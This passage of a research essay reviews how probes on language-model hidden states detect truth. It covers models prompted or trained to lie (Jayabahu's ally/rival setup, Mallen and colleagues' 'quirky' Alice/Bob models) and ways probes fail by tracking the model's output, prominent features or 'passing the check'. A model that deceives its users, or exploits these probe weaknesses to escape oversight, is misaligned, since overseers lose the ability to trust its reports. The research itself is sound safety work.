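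The ambiguity doesn't always lead to failure. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted to allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. But we can't tell from ordinary validation which outcome to expect. Jayabahu fitted one probe for Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt being tested and another on a differently worded prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

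The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probes may only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also tested a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was probably detecting the result of a computation. The models lied less consistently in this version.

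Correctness labels have a similar ambiguity. In mathematics and programming, training rewards answers that pass the check, so a probe could predict the labels by detecting "this will pass" instead of "this is correct". For code, researchers can sometimes separate the two by finding programs that pass a weak set of tests and fail a better one. They can't do this for every check, because the labels always record what the best available one accepts. A candidate that tracks what that check accepts will fit every label, so the third premise can hold only for rival candidates that someone has thought of and found a way to test.

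### From easy questions to hard ones

The hardest premise to test is that a choice made on checkable claims will carry over to uncheckable ones, because nobody can check the results there. Researchers can only imitate the situation by hiding labels they already have. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to make systematic mistakes.

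They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probe therefore had to cope with harder questions and untruthful answers at the same time. They measured the result as

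share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct labels for Alice. On average over the models and tasks, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, a logistic regression that reads each question with both possible answers, scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, the best result was 89% of the gap.

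These results suggest that a probe trained on easy questions with trusted labels can still work on harder ones, even when the model's output is false. The average combines very different results, however. The same method recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication, 81% for addition and only 49% for subtraction. Each probe was also tested only on the task it was trained on, so a probe trained on easy sums was tested on harder sums and not on other subjects such as medicine.

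The models must also have kept the knowledge that the probes recovered. Probes that Mallen and colleagues trained with correct labels on Bob's questions scored 0.862, almost as high as the 0.867 for Alice's. The hidden states could therefore reveal most of the mistakes, because training had added them to a model that still had the right answer. Mistakes that a model makes because it has learned something false would be harder to detect.

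Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. Jayabahu found the same pattern in probes fitted to allies, which often worked at earlier layers and reversed at later ones. In the later layers, a probe could score equally well on trusted questions whether it tracked the truth or the output, so that score might not reveal the problem.

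Label-free training did worse. Burns and colleagues' method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including the ones it would be tested on. This counts against the main reason for avoiding labels, that a label-free method can learn directly from questions people can't answer.

### Features that stand out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested label-free methods on data with more distractions than the usual benchmarks. It also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which were trained on labelled statements that one number is larger than another.

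One dataset had a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers picked one at random and changed it. Adding a character who agreed with that solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than two. None of these changes made a solution more or less likely to be correct, but the ones that lowered accuracy more were probably more prominent in the model's hidden states.

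Another dataset contained political claims, each with one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions of nearly all the methods matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. This was also true of the easy-to-hard probe, even though its labels came from a simple, unrelated task.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes to detect whether a model knows that a math problem is solvable and another to detect what the model says about whether it is solvable. In every model, what the model says was easier to detect. If this holds more widely, a method that finds the most prominent truth-like feature may tend to find what the model is going to say rather than what it knows.

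Canavan and colleagues tested a method close to choosing among candidates with a few trusted labels. It took up to 256 candidate directions, measured how well each identified true comparisons of numbers, and gave the better ones more weight. Combinations of this kind, built from the main directions of variation in the hidden states, were the only methods that tracked accuracy more than political leaning. But another version set the weights by agreement among the candidates, without labels, so the benefit may have come from combining many directions. None of the combinations was reliable across all the tests.

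Comparisons of numbers are also a poor source of labels. *How High Is 0.6?* showed that a probe trained only on "larger than" statements can learn a cue that reverses on "smaller than" statements. Using checked solutions to many kinds of problem would rule out more of the other explanations for what a probe detects. Even so, the easy-to-hard probe, trained on these simple labels, did surprisingly well at detecting malicious computer commands. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were harmless. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. A probe trained on simple labels can therefore work on a very different task, but these results give no way to predict when it will.

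Burns's idea for choosing without labels has a further problem, because it relies on a feature for human opinion giving uncertain scores where people don't know the answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, every method gave about as confident scores for the value judgements as for the mathematics. A confident score on an unanswerable question is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents the model's own view.

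### Four possible uses

The most ambitious use of a correctness probe would be to train it on checked answers and then treat its score on any claim as the model's view of that claim. This use has the weakest evidence. The probe may detect difficulty or what the model would endorse, it often loses accuracy on new subjects, and its training labels don't distinguish being correct from passing the check. If it failed on claims that can't be checked, there would be no labels to show the failure.

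A correctness probe can already help flag doubtful answers, even if it doesn't represent what the model takes to be true. The answers it flags only need to be wrong often enough to be worth reviewing, and people can keep measuring this by checking a sample. If another model can detect the same errors, it may be equally useful.

Flagging may also work without a truth probe. Mallen and colleagues recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector may have been reacting partly to Bob's name, but the name can't explain the whole result, because the detector was less accurate on the tasks where the models hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

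Checked answers can also supply the conflict cases needed to choose between a feature for correctness and one for self-judgement. Lu's data suggest that there are enough of them, at least for small models. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics answers included more than 150 cases of even the rarer kind, compared with the 15 labels in the example.

Conflict cases, where the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one, are best used to screen out candidate truth features. If a feature regularly scores endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, researchers can stop treating it as a truth feature, however high its overall AUROC. This conclusion doesn't depend on the results transferring to claims that can't be checked. A feature that passes may still not track what the model takes to be true. The evidence therefore favours using correctness labels to screen candidates over using a correctness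 probe as the truth probe.

Labelled answers are more useful than a probe trained on them for finding out what a model takes to be true. The trained probe is still useful for comparison. If it separates right from wrong answers to the same question much better than any candidate measure of the model's beliefs, the hidden states contain information that all the candidates miss.

Researchers could make the screening harder by choosing a candidate probe in some subjects and testing it in others whose labels they have kept hidden. The logic problems in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* would suit this well, because they use 30 proof structures of eight to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subjects. Researchers could therefore change the subject or the logic while keeping the other fixed. A probe that kept working through many such changes would be more likely to work on claims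 people can't check than one chosen from a single benchmark. But people can check the answers in all the test subjects, so a probe that tracks what the check would conclude, rather than what the model takes to be true, could still pass every time.
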